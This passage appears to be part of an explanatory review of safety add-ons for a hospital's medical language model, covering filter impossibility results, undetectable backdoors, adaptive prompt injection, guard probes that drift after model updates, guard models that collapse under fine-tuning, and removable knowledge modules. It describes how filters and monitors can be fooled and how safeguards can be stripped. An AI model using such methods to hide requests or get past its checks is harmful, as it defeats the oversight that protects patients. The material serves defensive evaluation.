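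| Answers | Any polynomial time | Hides puzzles in its answers | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The result about answers also depends on an unusual definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful because of the message locked inside it. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether a filter can recognise instructions for altering a prescription.

All four results show that a bad model exists, but there is no reason to think the hospital's model is one. The squarings have to happen one after another, and a transformer with 32 blocks does a fixed amount of work per token, so it would have to spread a long calculation over many generated tokens, where somebody might notice it. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, but reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks, including a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum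 contracts.

### Whether the result reaches an add-on

The hospital's modules work inside the model, so the main theorem doesn't cover them. If the model solved a puzzle in its first 20 blocks, the later blocks would need the decrypted request to act on it, so the modules there would receive hidden states that contain it. The modules would need no extra time because the model would already have solved the puzzle. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer internal checks to external ones. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also favors internal checks, for the practical reason that a guard outside the model can't use the information in its hidden states.

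Even with access to the information, the modules couldn't learn from the medical corpus which directions of a hidden state indicate a harmful request.

A dishonest supplier might also make the internals hard to interpret. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and activates with a secret trigger. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an inspector who can only query a model may be unable to detect a backdoor, whatever the type of model. For one simple type, they proved the same even for an inspector who sees every weight and all the training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to neural networks, but only if the developer's procedure ends by obfuscating the network (rewriting it so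 that nobody can work out how it operates). These theorems are about inspecting a model, so they don't establish what a module could read while the model processes the trigger.

Remapping resembles another filter that Ball and colleagues study, which can rewrite a prompt before passing it on. They show that if a watermark (a hidden signal in generated text) can survive a given class of edits, an attacker can hide a request that survives the same edits. This theorem doesn't apply directly to the add-on, which edits hidden states rather than words, but it is a reason not to assume that a small change to an input will destroy a hidden instruction.

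### Harmful answers that stay possible

Training a model to prefer safe answers usually makes harmful ones less likely without ruling them out. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe such training as a change of weights:

$$P'(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ scores the answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the training. The exponential is always positive, so an answer that was possible before training stays possible.

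This argument applies to the add-on because the model also uses exponentials to convert its token scores into probabilities. Every answer therefore keeps some probability whatever the modules do, unless rounding or the sampling settings remove it. In practice, that probability can be too small to matter. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful answer has a probability of one in a thousand, that exact answer has a probability of $10^{-150}$.

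Dutt and colleagues also claim that any filter limited to a fixed number of queries leaves the rate of harmful answers above some positive minimum. This is false for a filter that always returns a stock refusal, since it lets nothing harmful through. The claim is more plausible for filters that must return one of the model's own answers, and the team tested several of these. The simplest sampled multiple answers to each adversarial prompt and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. The table shows how often the returned answer was harmful.

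| Model | 1 answer sampled | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The possibility of harmful answers doesn't explain why the rates level off. If every answer from the Llama model had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful only about once in a million prompts, and a good judge would almost always find a safe one. The plateau must come from prompts that nearly always produce harmful answers, or from mistakes in the keyword scoring, which the team also used to measure harm. Letting the filter refuse would deal with those prompts, and a better detector would make fewer mistakes. None of the filters read hidden states. The one Dutt and colleagues call "white-box-inspired" used the length of an answer and a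 rough measure of confidence.

### Prompts aimed at the add-on

Attackers can adapt to a defence. Anyone who can use the assistant can revise a prompt until it works, and somebody with a copy of the modules can do so without being noticed. BarrierSteer, for example, was far better at stopping known attacks on Gemma than at stopping an attack that adapted to it. A map that leaves medical states unchanged also gives attackers a reason to make any harmful request look medical.

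*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material a model reads. They found that classifiers did little better than chance when the attack manipulated the context, and argue that a fixed policy must either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. The hospital should therefore ask testers who know how the modules work to attack the complete system. A separate harm detector would also help, because a prompt would then have to get past two different checks.

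### An update to the backbone

The defence can also fail without an attacker. A probe learns from one model's hidden states, and a new version of the model produces different ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. False alarms at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The comparisons covered 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters.

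False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. For a hospital that receives 10,000 harmless questions a day, that would mean about 1,500 mistaken refusals instead of 100. One probe, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, became too lenient. It caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before the model's update from version 0.1 to 0.2, and 36.5% after.

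AUROC fell by less than 0.006 in both cases. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when an update raises them all equally. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15%.

Shire and Kim turned this into a check that needs no new labels. They run stored harmless prompts through the old and new models and compute

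$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities afterwards. $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution above $z$. In the example, $G$ is about 15. A value of at least 2 or at most 0.5 triggers a warning. In tests on many layers, the check caught 92% of the probes whose false alarm rate had doubled or halved, and gave a false warning for 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%.

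The repair is to reset the threshold using the new model's scores for 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, average false alarms returned to within 2% of the target rate, but detection didn't always recover. In the case with the largest rise in false alarms, the repaired probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

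The hospital also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. With a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts in the collection can raise the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then catches at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Most of the damage occurred in updates that started from a base model. Updates from one chat model to another are closer to what the hospital would face, and two of the eight changed the false alarm rate by a factor of two or more.

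Nobody seems to have repeated this test with modules that change hidden states. Each ReLU in a bottleneck module acts as a threshold, and the hospital's add-on has 2,048 such thresholds, so an update could make the modules respond to the wrong inputs. Shire and Kim also tried translating the new hidden states back into the old ones with a linear map, which is closer to the repair an add-on would need. Harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones, but with the more flexible of two maps, the false alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. The hospital should keep the old backbone until engineers have retrained and retested the add-on.

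### Further training of the guard

A separate guard model doesn't depend on the backbone's hidden states, but engineers may change the guard itself. The hospital might train it on medical questions so that it blocks fewer of them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters for three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows how many of 20 harmful prompts each guard refused. The last column gives the results with an added penalty meant to prevent the damage.

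| Guard model | Before training | After harmless training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are fragile because they store the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in a few directions, which further training overwrites. By their measure, 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's hidden states lay in the directions they identified as important for safety.

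Granite Guardian's refusal rate collapsed to 0%, but none of its 20 outputs was a harmful answer either. Its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts became practically identical. The model may have stopped working altogether, and a test on ordinary classification would show whether it had. Counting refusals by keyword is also an odd way to measure a guard model, whose job is to label requests. Llama Guard refused only 5% of requests before the extra training, but that doesn't mean it labels them badly.

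A broader test of WildGuard is more convincing, because it used four benchmarks and another model judged the outputs. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after harmless training and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. The penalty changes the training loss to

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|F \odot U^\top\big(h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the hidden state before training and $h_\theta(x)$ the current one. The columns of $U$ are the directions that matter most for separating harmful from harmless prompts, $F$ gives each one a weight, and $\lambda$ grows when the task pulls against the penalty. The method needs labelled prompts, but a small set was enough here, with 40 entries of each kind and some repeats.

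The hospital can avoid the problem by leaving the guard's weights alone and adjusting only its threshold. If the hospital does train the guard, it should retest the guard on harmful prompts before using it. The software should also block a request when the guard's output is unclear. After Granite Guardian's collapse, software that blocked only the requests the guard explicitly refused would have let through all 20 prompts.

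### Removing the add-on

Someone with access to the files can remove the add-on and use the frozen base model, which keeps everything it learned in pretraining. Being able to remove the add-on also lets the hospital recover from a bad one.

Patients who only send text to the hospital's server can't remove the add-on, but a contractor with access to the server could. If the base model is public, an attacker can download it and run it without the add-on. Merging a LoRA adapter into the stored weights doesn't help much, because the original model is still available and anyone can train the merged one further. The hospital can make its software check the modules' hashes and refuse to start if they are missing. This protects its own service against mistakes and some tampering, but has no effect on a copy of the model running elsewhere.

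### Putting the knowledge in the removable part

A developer can turn the arrangement round, so that removing a module takes away dangerous knowledge instead of protection. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed such a method at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Before pretraining begins, they add a small module for each sensitive subject to the feed-forward part of every block, which then computes

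$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the large core network, the other $E_i$ are the subject modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, which is switched on, but updates the shared weights only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Training on general text always updates the shared weights, and a random module is sometimes switched on so that the model works well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete any module.

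In the main experiment, models with 800 million parameters were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting the module for a subject made the model about as bad at predicting text on that subject as a model that had never trained on it.

The table shows results from a smaller experiment on children's stories, where story topics stood in for the sensitive subjects. A score of 0.8 means the model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. MaxEnt is a method for making an already trained model forget. The last column shows scores after the team tried to bring back the removed topics with a little further training.

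| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA added to a model trained on filtered text | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Retraining restored almost everything MaxEnt had removed. It restored less with GRAM, which ended up close to the models trained on filtered text. But the retraining used little data, about half a million tokens per subject even in the main experiment, and Roland and colleagues expect more data to restore some of what any of these methods removes.

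Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. They note, however, that larger models still predicted those subjects better than smaller ones did.

GRAM has an advantage when labels are missing. With half of the training text unlabelled, it scored 0.60 on removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

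GRAM produced five versions of the model in one training run, whereas filtering needed five. The four modules in the main experiment together have about 197 million weights, a quarter as many as the original model. The larger obstacle is that a developer has to use the method from the start of pretraining, so the hospital can't apply it to a finished model. Anthropic has not used it in its production models. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't yet know how instruction tuning would affect the separation.

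The LoRA version is closest to the hospital's design because it attaches an adapter to a frozen model. In the main experiment, it separated the subjects about as well as GRAM. The base model had never trained on the sensitive subjects, so removing the adapter would also remove that knowledge.

Neither version would help with the prescription question, because pharmacists need the same knowledge to spot forgeries. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate harmful and useful abilities that overlap this much.
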